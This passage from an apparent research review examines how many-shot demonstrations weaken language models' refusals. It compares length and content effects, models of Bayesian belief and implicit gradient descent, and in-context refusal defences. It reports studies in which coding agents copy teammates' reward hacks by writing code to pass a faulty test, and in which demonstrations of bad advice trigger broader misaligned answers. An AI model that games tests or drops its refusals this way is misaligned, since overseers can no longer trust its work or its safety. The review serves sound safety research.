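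Length predicted the loss of refusal better than the number of examples or their harmfulness did. Harmless examples weakened refusals about as much as harmful ones. As prompts grew, though, the attack success rate typically rose, fell and then rose again. Kim and colleagues argue that ordinary in-context learning would not produce this pattern, since more examples usually improve performance, and they suspect a basic weakness in how models process long text.

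With 50 requests, each accounts for two percentage points, and a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 points. The five orderings reuse the same requests, so they show how much the order matters but provide little evidence about results on other requests. Small differences between the curves could easily be noise, but the broad similarity between the results for harmful and harmless examples is harder to attribute to noise.

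A bigger limitation is that most of the comparisons used an instruction that already pushed the model to comply. With a plain instruction to be helpful, the models mostly resisted. Kim and colleagues chose the 50 requests because models refused them under the plain instruction, which doesn't guarantee that models would refuse them under the other one. The instruction may therefore have caused some of the harmful answers, with the long text only making it more or less effective. The experiments are good evidence that length affects whether an existing attack succeeds, but weak evidence that a long, harmless prompt makes a model unsafe for an ordinary user.

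One of their results is also evidence against a basic weakness in processing long text. Harmful examples made the base version of Llama 3.1 8B less safe and harmless ones had little effect, much as the learning account predicts. In the chat version, harmful examples had less effect and harmless ones had more. Both versions have the same architecture, so a limit built into it should have affected both, and something in the chat training must have caused the difference.

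### The case for content

In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) ran similar comparisons without an instruction that pushed the models to comply. They presented the examples as earlier turns in a conversation and tested four open models on 1,404 harmful requests, each with two random draws of examples.

Dai and Patel kept the number of examples fixed and varied the share that were harmful from none to all. Compliance with harmful requests generally rose with that share in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B. In GPT-OSS-20B, compliance stayed low throughout, though the share still had a statistically detectable effect in prompts with 32 or more examples. Prompt length could still vary somewhat, because harmful and harmless answers can differ in length. Dai and Patel reduced this difference by cutting off every example at 2,000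 characters.

They also kept the number of harmful examples fixed and added harmless ones, which made the prompt longer without moving the harmful examples any further from the final request. To summarise the results, they fitted

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\ln(N_h+1) + \beta_2\ln(N_b+1)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model complies, $N_h$ is the number of harmful examples and $N_b$ the number of harmless ones. A negative $\beta_2$ means that harmless examples make compliance less likely. The last column below converts each value into the effect of adding 31 harmless examples, for which $\ln(N_b+1)$ is about 3.5.

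| Model | $\beta_2$ | Odds of compliance multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.201 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.178 | 0.54 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −0.012 (not significant) | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | 1.12 |

Two models refused more often as the prompt grew, the opposite of what we would expect if length made models more compliant. Rearranging the same mix of 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples also changed compliance, by up to 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. Length can't explain these differences, because it was the same in every arrangement.

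Harmless examples weakened the refusals of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B in one study and strengthened them in the other. The most likely reason is the difference in their instructions. Helpful answers may look like obedience after an order to comply with everything, but like normal assistant behaviour in an ordinary conversation. Nobody has tested this by changing only the instruction. Dai and Patel's longest prompts had at most about 64,000 tokens, assuming four characters per token, so length could still have a separate effect in longer prompts.

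Training may explain some of the disagreement between models. Dai and Patel tested OLMo at several stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning, harmless examples made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, with a $\beta_2$ of +0.092. The effect was no longer detectable after preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. A model can evidently learn from harmless examples to answer everything, at least at some stages of training. Kim and colleagues suggest something similar as one possible explanation of their own results. If they are right, part of the apparent effect of length in their data comes from the model learning from the examples.

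### Long prompts without examples

Padding a prompt with irrelevant text tests the effect of length without demonstrations. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) used this method on AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a search engine. The tasks came from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks and harmless counterparts.

Padding changed how often the agents refused, but not in a consistent direction. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while GPT-5's stayed high throughout. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less at first and then more as the padding approached the limit of its context window. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from around 80% to about 10% according to the abstract, but by half according to the main text.

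The fall in Grok's refusal rate did not make it more dangerous, because by then it could no longer complete the harmless tasks either. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks also dropped, from 80% to 40%. A refusal rate can therefore change for reasons that have little to do with safety. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals.

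In the many-shot results, by contrast, all five models that Anil and colleagues tested moved towards the demonstrated personality as examples accumulated, and all seven that Zhang and colleagues tested became less safe. If length were the main cause, padding alone should have pushed most models in the same direction.

Length can still do damage by weakening safety instructions in the system prompt, which comes at the start of the text. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, inserted varying amounts of harmless text between such instructions and a known jailbreak, using the 4-billion-weight model Qwen3.5-4B. The instructions protected the model well when prompts were short, but less as the padding grew. With enough padding, the model did worse with the instructions than without them.

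Defences that changed the model's internal computation at every token kept working at all the lengths tested. One adds a fixed pattern to the activations, and others are small trained add-ons called adapters. Lowet and Kurzeja had expected this difference, because earlier work had found that a model's attention to a system prompt weakens as a conversation goes on, whereas a change applied at every token is never far from the request.

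Fading attention doesn't explain the whole result, though. If the model only stopped attending to the instructions, their benefit should shrink to zero, but it became negative. Lowet and Kurzeja tested padding with only one type of attack, so the size of the effect may not carry over to others. Padding made less difference without a defence: the model resisted the attack 44.8% of the time with no padding, 52.5% with the least padding and 35.9% with the most.

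The same fading could help explain Kim and colleagues' unsteady curves. Their instruction to comply also came at the start, and if its effect weakened as the prompt grew, the attack success rate would fall for a while. Fading would not explain why the rate rose again.

Long conversations also mix the effects of length and content. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that models were almost completely safe at the start of a conversation with a persistent adversarial user, but only about 45% safe by depth 11. Later in the conversations, the simulated user's messages often looked harmless, but the assistant's safety did not recover. Its earlier concessions were still in the prompt and may have served as demonstrations. The researchers caution that harmless-looking messages can still pursue a harmful aim, so the accumulated text may not be the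 only cause.

### From bad advice to unrelated questions

Demonstrations can also change answers on topics they never mention, and in these cases it is easier to rule out prompt length as the cause. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer starts to give bad answers to unrelated questions. Afonin and colleagues showed in 2025 that examples in a prompt can have the same effect, which they attribute to a conflict between staying safe and following the context.

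Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a prompt containing eight examples of reckless advice about either money or extreme sports. They then asked 64 questions, many about unrelated matters such as wishes and philosophy. The model advised one user who felt isolated after moving abroad to cut off their existing social support. The researchers repeated the test with ten separate sets of examples for each topic, and another model judged the answers.

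When the bad advice appeared as an assistant's earlier answers, Gemini gave misaligned answers about 30% of the time. When the same advice appeared as excerpts from documents, the rate was below 1%. On the 35 questions furthest from the examples' topics, the rates were 28.6% with earlier answers and 1.1% with excerpts when the advice was about money, and 31.4% and 1.4% when it was about sports.

The excerpts lacked the original questions, so the two versions differed somewhat in length as well as presentation. In a further test, Liu and colleagues controlled for length by pairing each harmful text with a safe one on the same topic and within two words of its length. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to the 35 questions.

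| Text in the prompt | How the prompt presented it | Money | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | As information | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Harmful | As behaviour to follow | 54.3 | 54.3 |
| Safe | As information | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Safe | As behaviour to follow | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Length can't account for the difference between 54.3% and zero, and harmful content alone had almost no effect. The model had to treat the text as an example of how to behave, which distinguishes a demonstration from other text in a prompt.

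The effect depends heavily on the model. It was smaller in Grok 4.1 than in Gemini, with a gap of 10.9 points between the two presentations of the financial advice, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no effect. As the prompt grew, Gemini refused more often, which weakened the effect and made longer prompts safer for that model.

A system message that marked the text as untrusted evidence removed the effect. In each of four tests, none of the 105 answers was misaligned. These prompts were short, and Lowet and Kurzeja's results are a good reason to check whether the message would still work in a long one.

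### Cheating among teams of agents

When agents work together, one agent's output becomes part of another's prompt, so a demonstration can reach a model without an attacker. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with programming problems that included one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. An honest agent could accept the failure or report the fault, while a cheating agent wrote code to produce the wrong answer the test expected, which the instructions forbade. Gaming a check without doing the task properly is called reward hacking.

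OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams, the agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code that marked each submission as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That comparison probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat. The cheats came from real teammates working on the same problems, and some problems may simply have been easier to cheat on. An agent given one of those would have been more likely both to see a cheat and to cheat itself. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats each record contained:

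| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single example still had a large effect. The 44% starting rate for gpt-5.6-luna is probably due to a sentence in the team instructions that told agents code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, that sentence alone raised cheating from 4 of 68 agents to 30 of 68.

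Relabelling the same cheat also changed how often agents copied it. Adding one line to the record, about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, lowered copying from 96% to 68%. The line made the record slightly longer, so length can't explain the drop. Length also can't explain why one dishonest submission influenced the agents so much more than honest ones. The record's content explains both results, because the agents could see a method that works and whether the system tolerated it.

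Seeing a cheating method influenced agents even when the cheat had not been approved. An AI reviewer checking the code accepted only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated. Honest failures also had some influence. In a separate test, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those shown an empty record.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found the same kind of spread with a different control. They trained a coding model until it learned to trick the program that ran the tests, then gave samples of its code to other models as references for new tasks. With ten samples, Claude Opus 4.7 used such a trick in 84.9% of its submissions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%, but GPT-5.5 did so in only 0.4%. When the samples came from models that had missed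 one of the two training steps that produced this behaviour, the rates were close to zero, so the spread depended on the samples containing the trick.

The two studies rank the companies' models differently. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's tests and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, while every OpenAI model tested became more likely to cheat. The studies used different versions of the models and different kinds of cheating, so a model's resistance to one bad example doesn't reliably predict its resistance to another. Hu and colleagues also note that a model may fail to copy a trick because it can't carry it out.

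Agents kept cheating on new problems, but only while the original record was still in the prompt. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%. This is how in-context learning should behave, since its effect depends on the text being in the prompt. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, compared with 2% of the rest. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

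## Two explanations: updated beliefs and implicit fine-tuning

Researchers have proposed two explanations of how unsafe examples in a prompt can overcome a model's refusal training. In the updated-beliefs explanation, the examples lead the model to assign a higher probability to compliance, because a transcript full of compliance probably continues with more of it. In the implicit fine-tuning explanation, processing the examples changes the model's computation much as a short round of training on them would.

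### Prior odds and evidence

Zhang and colleagues treat a safety-trained model as a mixture of two modes, a safe one and an unsafe one. Before the model has seen any examples, the unsafe mode has probability $\lambda$. Safety training makes $\lambda$ small, but they assume it never reaches zero.

By Bayes' rule, each example $d_i$ multiplies the odds of the unsafe mode by a ratio, which is the example's probability in the unsafe mode divided by its probability in the safe mode. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so after $k$ examples

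$$\ln\frac{p(\text{unsafe})}{p(\text{safe})} = \ln\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{p(d_i \mid d_{<i}, \text{unsafe})}{p(d_i \mid d_{<i}, \text{safe})}$$

where $d_{<i}$ stands for the examples before $d_i$. If the terms in the sum average $\alpha$, the right side becomes

$$L = \ln\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} + k\alpha$$

and the probability of the unsafe mode is $1/(1+e^{-L})$. (Papers also use $\alpha$ for the exponent of the power law, which is a different quantity.) The two modes are equally likely when $L$ is zero, which happens at

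$$k = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1, so each example is about 1.1 times as likely in the unsafe mode as in the safe one. If $\lambda$ is 0.001, the log-odds start at −6.9 and reach zero after about 69 examples. If $\lambda$ is 0.000001, they start at −13.8 and reach zero after about 138. Making the unsafe mode a thousand times less likely at the start only doubles the number of examples an attacker needs. The table gives the probability of the unsafe mode, in percent, for these two cases and a third in which $\alpha$ is half as large.

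| Examples | λ = 0.001, α = 0.1 | λ = 0.000001, α = 0.1 | λ = 0.001, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 12.9 | 0.01 | 1.2 |
| 69 | 50 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 95.7 | 2.2 | 12.9 |
| 138 | 99.9 | 50 | 50 |
| 200 | 100 | 99.8 | 95.7 |

Halving $\alpha$ delays the halfway point exactly as much as the thousandfold lower prior does, and it also makes the change more gradual. Whatever the prior, the climb from 10% to 90% takes 44 examples when $\alpha$ is 0.1 and 88 when it is 0.05.

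This S-shaped curve explains why Claude 2.0 barely reacted to 8 examples but gave many harmful answers after 128. But a constant $\alpha$ fits that model's results badly. Averaged over the four categories of request, each added example raised the log-odds of a harmful answer by about 0.11 between 16 and 32 examples, but by only 0.007 between 128 and 205. At the earlier pace, the rate of harmful answers would have passed 50% after about 52 examples, but it was still below 50% at 128.

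Averaging may explain some of the slowdown. If requests differ in their priors, the easy ones flip early and leave the stubborn ones, so the average rises slowly even if $\alpha$ is constant for each request. Evidence may also really count for less as it accumulates, and *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* builds this into its formula:

$$L = b + \gamma N^{1-\delta}$$

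Here $b$ is the prior log-odds, $N$ is the number of examples, $\gamma$ sets the strength of the evidence and $\delta$ sets how fast its growth slows. The crossover comes at $N = (-b/\gamma)^{1/(1-\delta)}$. If $\delta$ were 0.5, doubling the size of the prior log-odds would quadruple the number of examples needed. The prior that took 138 examples in the simple formula would then take four times 69, or 276, so a low prior helps a defender more if evidence has diminishing returns.

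In tests of this formula on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with yes/no personality questions, its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. For the number of examples at the crossover, the correlation was 0.97. These results don't show whether short prompts predict long ones, because the researchers also steered the model, which means adding a fixed pattern to its activations, and held out data from certain steering strengths. The slowdown also doesn't follow from Bayes' rule, since evidence from independent examples should grow in proportion to their number. The researchers added the discount because earlier work had found a power law.

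### A Bayesian law for the whole curve

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned the same idea into a formula for the probability of the next example after $n$ examples of one task:

$$p(\text{next}) = \frac{(P^+)^{Kn+1}\rho^+ + (P^-)^{Kn+1}\rho^-}{(P^+)^{Kn}\rho^+ + (P^-)^{Kn}\rho^-}$$

$P^+$ is the probability that the demonstrated task gives to such an example, and $P^-$ is the probability that other tasks give to it. The priors of the demonstrated task and of the others are $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$. $K$ measures how efficiently the model learns, so an example with $K = 0.5$ counts as half an update. (It is not the floor of the power law, which has the same letter.)

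The fraction is easier to understand as a weighted average:

$$p(\text{next}) = w_n P^+ + (1-w_n)P^-, \qquad \ln\frac{w_n}{1-w_n} = \ln\frac{\rho^+}{\rho^-} + nK\ln\frac{P^+}{P^-}$$

The weight $w_n$ is the model's current belief in the demonstrated task. Its log-odds have the same form as before, with $K\ln(P^+/P^-)$ in place of $\alpha$. If the demonstrated task starts out unlikely, the probability of the next example begins near $P^-$ and climbs towards $P^+$.

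To derive the law, Arora and colleagues assumed that all the examples are identical. Real examples differ, and $K$ has to absorb the difference.

Arora and colleagues first tested the law on small models they trained themselves, where they knew the right answer. The training text came from five equally common random processes, each with its own pattern of producing symbols. They then gave the models runs of examples from one process and fitted four formulas to the results. The bounded power law below is the variant that also works for a prompt with no examples. Errors are relative to the average probability, so 0.05 means about 5%.

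| Formula | Error when fitted to the whole curve | Error when predicting the last 95% from the first 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian law | 0.0279 | 0.0493 |
| Power law | 0.0274 | 0.0621 |
| Bounded power law | 0.0272 | 0.1138 |
| Logistic curve | 0.0268 | 0.0814 |

The Bayesian law fit the curves used to estimate it no better than the other laws did, but its extrapolation error was about a fifth lower than the power law's. Extrapolation is the harder test, since a flexible formula can fit a curve without capturing the process behind it. The fitted values also made sense. The priors were roughly equal, as the five processes were, and $K$ was higher when each example was longer and so more informative.

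The Bayesian law's advantage mostly disappeared with real models. Across seven Llama and Gemma chat models with 1 to 405 billion weights, the average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.168 for the power law and 0.160 for the logistic curve. Most of the differences between formulas were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues therefore say their results are compatible with a Bayesian interpretation, but do not claim to have proved it.

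### What safety training changes

Arora and colleagues also used the law to compare Llama 3.1 8B before and after chat training. On harmful requests and three personality tests, chat training had lowered the prior for the unsafe behaviour. But with enough examples, its posterior probability approached 1 in both versions. They conclude that alignment made unsafe behaviour less likely at the start but no harder to learn from examples.

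This agrees with the earlier finding on Claude models that further safety training mainly raised the intercept of the power law. In terms of beliefs, this would be the case of a thousandfold lower $\lambda$ and an unchanged $\alpha$. But the conclusion rests on one pair of models and on parameters from a formula that fits real models no better than the alternatives. A different formula might attribute the same curve to a different mix of starting point and speed of learning.

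When Arora and colleagues trained the small models further on only one of the five processes, the prior shifted towards that process, though more slowly in the larger ones. Preference optimisation changed the prior and also lowered the probabilities that the models gave to typical symbols, even for the favoured process. All four formulas fitted worse as it went on. Whether safety training changes only the prior may therefore depend on the method and on how long the training lasts.

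### Are there two modes?

Zhang and colleagues looked for the two modes inside Qwen3-VL-8B by collecting activations from its responses to different prompts, compressing them, and testing how many clusters described them best. They used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which balances closeness of fit against the number of parameters, with lower scores being better. Two clusters scored best, at 96,813, compared with 100,988 for one, 100,323 for three and 104,936 for four.

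The belief account predicts two clusters, but other processes could produce them too. The activations came from the model's responses, and refusals use very different words from helpful answers, so any process that leads a model to refuse sometimes and comply at other times would probably produce two clusters. The clustering therefore doesn't show that the model holds a belief about which mode it is in.

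Zhang and colleagues also tested whether their theory could predict attack success rates that they had not used for fitting. Its formula for the rate is

$$p_s + (p_h - p_s)\,p(\text{unsafe})$$

where $p_h$ and $p_s$ are the chances of a harmful answer in the unsafe and safe modes. The predictions were off by about 3 percentage points on average. That is close enough to be useful, but the equation they fitted was an ordinary logistic regression on features of the prompt, such as the number and share of harmful examples. It left out $p_h$ and $p_s$ and did not estimate $\lambda$ or $\alpha$ separately. The test supports an S-shaped curve, which many theories would predict.

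Their own results again suggest that $\alpha$ is not constant. For GPT-5.4 with text prompts, each of the first four examples raised the log-odds of a harmful answer by about 0.31, and each of the next eight raised them by about 0.10. (The alterations to the examples may account for part of the first figure.)

### Context as a change of weights

The gradient account builds on gradient descent, the method by which models ordinarily learn. Gradient descent works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the model's error, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), which gave an early version of the account, studied small models trained only on simple regression problems, where the task is to find the line or formula that fits a set of numbers. In some cases, the trained weights matched a design that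 carries out gradient descent on the examples in the prompt.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, offer a more general argument. In each block of a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, an attention layer gathers information from earlier in the prompt and passes the result to a small network, which first multiplies it by a matrix of weights $W$. Let $a$ be what the attention layer would pass on for the query alone, and let $\delta$ be what the examples add. Then

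$$W(a+\delta) = (W+\Delta W)\,a, \qquad \Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

The left side is the actual computation, with the examples in the prompt. The right side gives the same output with no examples but different weights. If $W$, $a$ and $\delta$ were single numbers, with $W = 2$, $a = 1$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the examples would raise the product from 2 to 3. Removing the examples and raising $W$ from 2 to 3 would give the same product.

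$\Delta W$ is a rank-one matrix. It changes how the network treats inputs that point in the direction of $a$ and has no effect on inputs at right angles to $a$. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the argument to later blocks, positions before the last, and layer normalisation, a rescaling step in real transformers.

The equality is exact, but it proves less than the phrase "implicit fine-tuning" suggests. The model never computes $\Delta W$, and its weights stay the same. $\Delta W$ also depends on the query through $a$, so each query token has its own, whereas fine-tuning produces a single set of weights that the model uses for all future queries. And the equality holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained model that can't learn anything from examples.

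Adding the examples one by one gives a series of such changes, which Dherin and colleagues write as gradient descent. They note that any series of additive changes can be written this way, because one can always choose an error measure that produces it. Their experiments are more informative. The changes resembled those from real training on the same examples, both in how fast the error fell and in the direction of the changes. Those experiments used small transformers trained on linear regression, and Innocenti and Achour also checked their extension only on that task.

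### Activations that drift towards compliance

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to refusals. The paper's measurement is much stronger than its theory.

They put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples before a fixed harmful request and recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at the last token of the prompt. They then projected these activations onto a two-dimensional map they had already built from harmful and harmless requests presented alone. The two kinds of request occupy different regions of this map.

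After one example, the model's internal representations of the harmful request still lay among those of other harmful requests, which these models refuse. Although the wording of the request stayed the same, its representations moved closer to those of harmless requests with each increase in the number of examples, and after 16 they formed a separate cluster on the harmless side.

The map shows only two of several thousand dimensions. Each added example also made the prompt longer, so without a matching series of harmless examples, some of the drift could be due to length. Still, the steady movement in two models from different companies is good evidence that the change builds up gradually, even where the number of harmful answers would rise suddenly.

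The theory is meant to explain the drift. Chen and colleagues take the rank-one argument from Dherin and colleagues and then suppose that $N$ harmful examples act like one small gradient step on the NLL of their answers. If $Z$ is the activation for the request, $\theta$ the weights, $\eta$ the step size and $\mathcal{L}_i$ the NLL of the $i$-th harmful answer, the shift is approximately

$$\Delta Z \approx -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta Z\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i$$

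Each term is the change in the activation from a small training step on one example. The formula is a first-order approximation, which treats a curve as a straight line and so is accurate only for small steps.

Chen and colleagues describe this as a proof that the examples move the activations in the direction of fine-tuning, but they assume the key step. They define the shifted activation as the result of a gradient step and then calculate its direction. The exact result from Dherin and colleagues doesn't justify this assumption, because its error measure need not be the NLL of harmful answers. A shift large enough to move a request from one region of the map to the other may also be too large for a first-order approximation to be accurate. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation does not capture every detail of a model's architecture or alignment training.

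Another problem is that the formula divides by $N$, so it gives the average effect of the examples rather than their total. With a fixed step size, it therefore predicts about the same shift for sixteen similar examples as for one. To reproduce the drift, the step size would have to grow with the number of examples, and nothing in the theory implies that it should.

A direct check would be to fine-tune a copy of the model slightly on the same 16 examples and see whether the request's activations move in the same direction. The drift measurement doesn't include that comparison, so it supports the claim that activations change step by step, but not that the steps are those of gradient descent.

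### Do real models learn this way?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, had already made that kind of comparison for harmless tasks, using outputs instead of activations. They gave LLaMA-7B up to eight examples from each of four text classification datasets. They also fine-tuned the model on the same examples, tested it without them in the prompt, and compared the two sets of predictions.

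The predictions differed clearly. Shen and colleagues compared the ten most likely next tokens in each case. The predictions from two prompts with the same examples in different orders matched each other more closely than either matched those of the fine-tuned model. In-context learning was also usually more accurate. With eight examples of news topics, fine-tuning reached only 42% accuracy, and it took 512 examples to reach 69%. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model uses the examples in the prompt to recognise a task it already knows (task retrieval), while fine-tuning on so few examples overfits.

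Shen and colleagues also object to the evidence from regression. The models in those experiments had trained only on sequences of regression examples, whereas a language model trains on ordinary text. At the size of LLaMA-7B, one hand-built design would need some weight matrices to be more than 99.99% zeros, and the real matrices have a far smaller share of zeros. They conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

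Their results are strong evidence against the claim that learning from a prompt and ordinary fine-tuning are the same algorithm, but they don't rule out a looser resemblance. Their fine-tuning ran for 200 passes over the examples, far more than one small step, and they could not test every subset of weights that might contain a smaller learner. They also used LLaMA-7B, which is now an old model. The exact rank-one equality would hold whatever the experiments found, so these results don't affect it.

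### Order, repetition and length

Both explanations predict that harmful answers become more common as the number of harmful examples grows, so we can't use the rising curve to distinguish between them. Tests that reorder the examples, repeat them or add filler are more informative.

| Change to the prompt | Belief account in its simple form | Gradient account | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same examples in another order | No change | No change if the model averages over all the examples, some change if it takes one step for each | Often a large change |
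| One example repeated many times | Each copy counts fully, or later copies count for less | Each copy pushes the same way, with a shrinking effect | No direct test on refusals in these studies |
| Neutral filler | No change | Possibly a change, in no fixed direction | Changes in both directions |

Both explanations have trouble accounting for the effect of example order. A sum is the same in any order, so the formula with $k\alpha$ cannot explain the 35-point differences that Dai and Patel found in Gemma when they rearranged one set of examples. Full-batch gradient descent cannot explain them either, because it averages over all the examples before each step. Variants that take one step per example can depend on order, but Shen and colleagues found that in-context learning was more sensitive to order than those variants.

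Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a related requirement. A Bayesian learner learns nothing new from data it generates from its own predictions, so those predictions should not drift on average. The researchers gave models 50 coin flips and had them continue the series. Most models stayed within the expected range over 25 further flips, but they often left it over 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly drifted. Falck and colleagues consider the Bayesian hypothesis false for the models they tested, which included Llama 2, Mistral 7B and GPT-4.

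Coin flips are a strict test because their order carries no information, whereas the order of a conversation often does. If an assistant refuses ten requests and then answers ten, it has apparently stopped refusing, and a reader would expect more answers. The full formula from Zhang and colleagues allows for this because each term depends on the examples before it; only the shortcut with a constant $\alpha$ loses the order. However, a theory in which every example's weight depends on its position predicts much less.

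Zhang and colleagues argue that the effect depends on the accumulated evidence rather than its placement. When they spread the same examples over several turns of a conversation, harmful answers from Qwen3-VL-8B rose in the same pattern as with a single turn. But with eight text examples, the rate of harmful answers was 47% over several turns and 53% in a single turn, so presentation seems to have made some difference.

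The weaker claim that models are Bayesian on average holds up better against these objections. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that order effects refute an exact equivalence, but argues that Bayesian inference still describes average behaviour. *Belief Dynamics* also fits averages over many prompts. Average behaviour can follow Bayes' rule closely even when behaviour on single prompts does not, so a Bayesian model can forecast a success rate but not the result of one particular prompt.

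Versions of the belief account differ on how much a repeated example should count. In the law from Arora and colleagues, the hundredth copy of an example counts as much as the first. Under careful Bayesian updating, later copies would count for much less, because after one or two copies, another is highly likely in both modes and so gives almost no evidence about which mode is active. Zhang and colleagues therefore subtract a term for examples that overlap. In the gradient account, each copy would push the model the same way until it predicted that answer confidently and had little error left to correct. Yan and colleagues found that repeated sentences became almost certain to recur, but copying a sentence is different from applying its lesson to a new request.

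The simple belief account can't explain why padding changed refusals, because filler that is equally likely in both modes doesn't change the log-odds. The gradient account allows for a change, but it doesn't predict that padding would make one model refuse more and another refuse less. Both accounts probably need an additional factor to explain these effects, such as fading attention to the system prompt.

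### Results that would tell them apart

The drift in activations seems at first to favour the gradient account, but the belief account predicts it too. *Belief Dynamics* assumes that a model stores its log-odds along a direction in its activations, so that more evidence moves the activations further along it. Steering the model in that direction acted like a change in the prior, and its effect added to that of the examples:

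$$L = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\delta}$$

where $m$ is the strength of the steering and $a$ the model's sensitivity to it. On this view, the requests in the study by Chen and colleagues drifted because the model was becoming more confident that this assistant answers such things.

The two studies of activations are compatible. Chen and colleagues found that activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had answered, moved gradually, while Zhang and colleagues found that activations in the responses formed two clusters. A belief that changes gradually and switches the model from one kind of answer to the other at a threshold would produce both results, but so would any other gradual change with a threshold.

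Experiments that keep the examples but change what they are evidence of are more useful. Vaid did this with a line about an audit, which made agents copy a cheat less often. Liu and colleagues did it by presenting harmful text either as behaviour to follow or as information. The belief account explains both effects easily, because text about how someone else behaved is weak evidence of how this assistant will behave. Under Chen and colleagues' formula, the harmful answers should keep pushing the model towards compliance whatever their label.

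This is the best evidence for the belief account, though it isn't conclusive. A label changes how the model processes everything after it, so the label could change the gradients too. The effect Liu and colleagues reported also appeared in only some models.

A stricter test would use short prompts to estimate the prior and the evidence each example provides, then predict the crossover in long prompts. The Bayesian law passed a test of this kind on small artificial models. It would have much more support if it also predicted the refusals of current chat models better than the power law, with each request analysed separately so that averaging could not distort the curve.

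The decisive test of the gradient account compares the effects of a prompt with those of a small amount of real training on the same examples, measured on the same requests. If the account is right, the prompt and the training should shift activations in nearly the same direction, and the prompt's shift should be closer to the training's than the shift from harmless examples of equal length is. One fixed change to the weights should also reproduce the prompt's effect on requests that the researchers did not use to calculate that change. Dherin and colleagues achieved this approximately for linear regression by combining the separate changes for up to 100 queries into one.

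Both accounts could also be partly right, since the belief account concerns how a model's answers depend on its examples, and the gradient account concerns the computation that produces those answers. A model might keep something like a running belief by moving its activations a little with each example. The belief account currently makes more useful predictions, because its parameters correspond to things a developer can try to change. Lowering $\lambda$ delays the shift to unsafe answers, while lowering $\alpha$ reduces the effect of every unsafe example.

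## Safe examples as a defence

Making a model less responsive to unsafe examples usually means retraining it. A developer who can't do that can still add examples of refusal to the part of the prompt they control. If the model treats examples of compliance as evidence of how the assistant behaves, it should treat examples of refusal the same way.

### Refusals at the start of the prompt

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, called this in-context defence. The developer collects a few harmful requests, pairs each one with a refusal, and places the pairs ahead of whatever the user sends. With $k$ pairs, the model receives

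$$[x_1, y_1, \dots, x_k, y_k, x]$$

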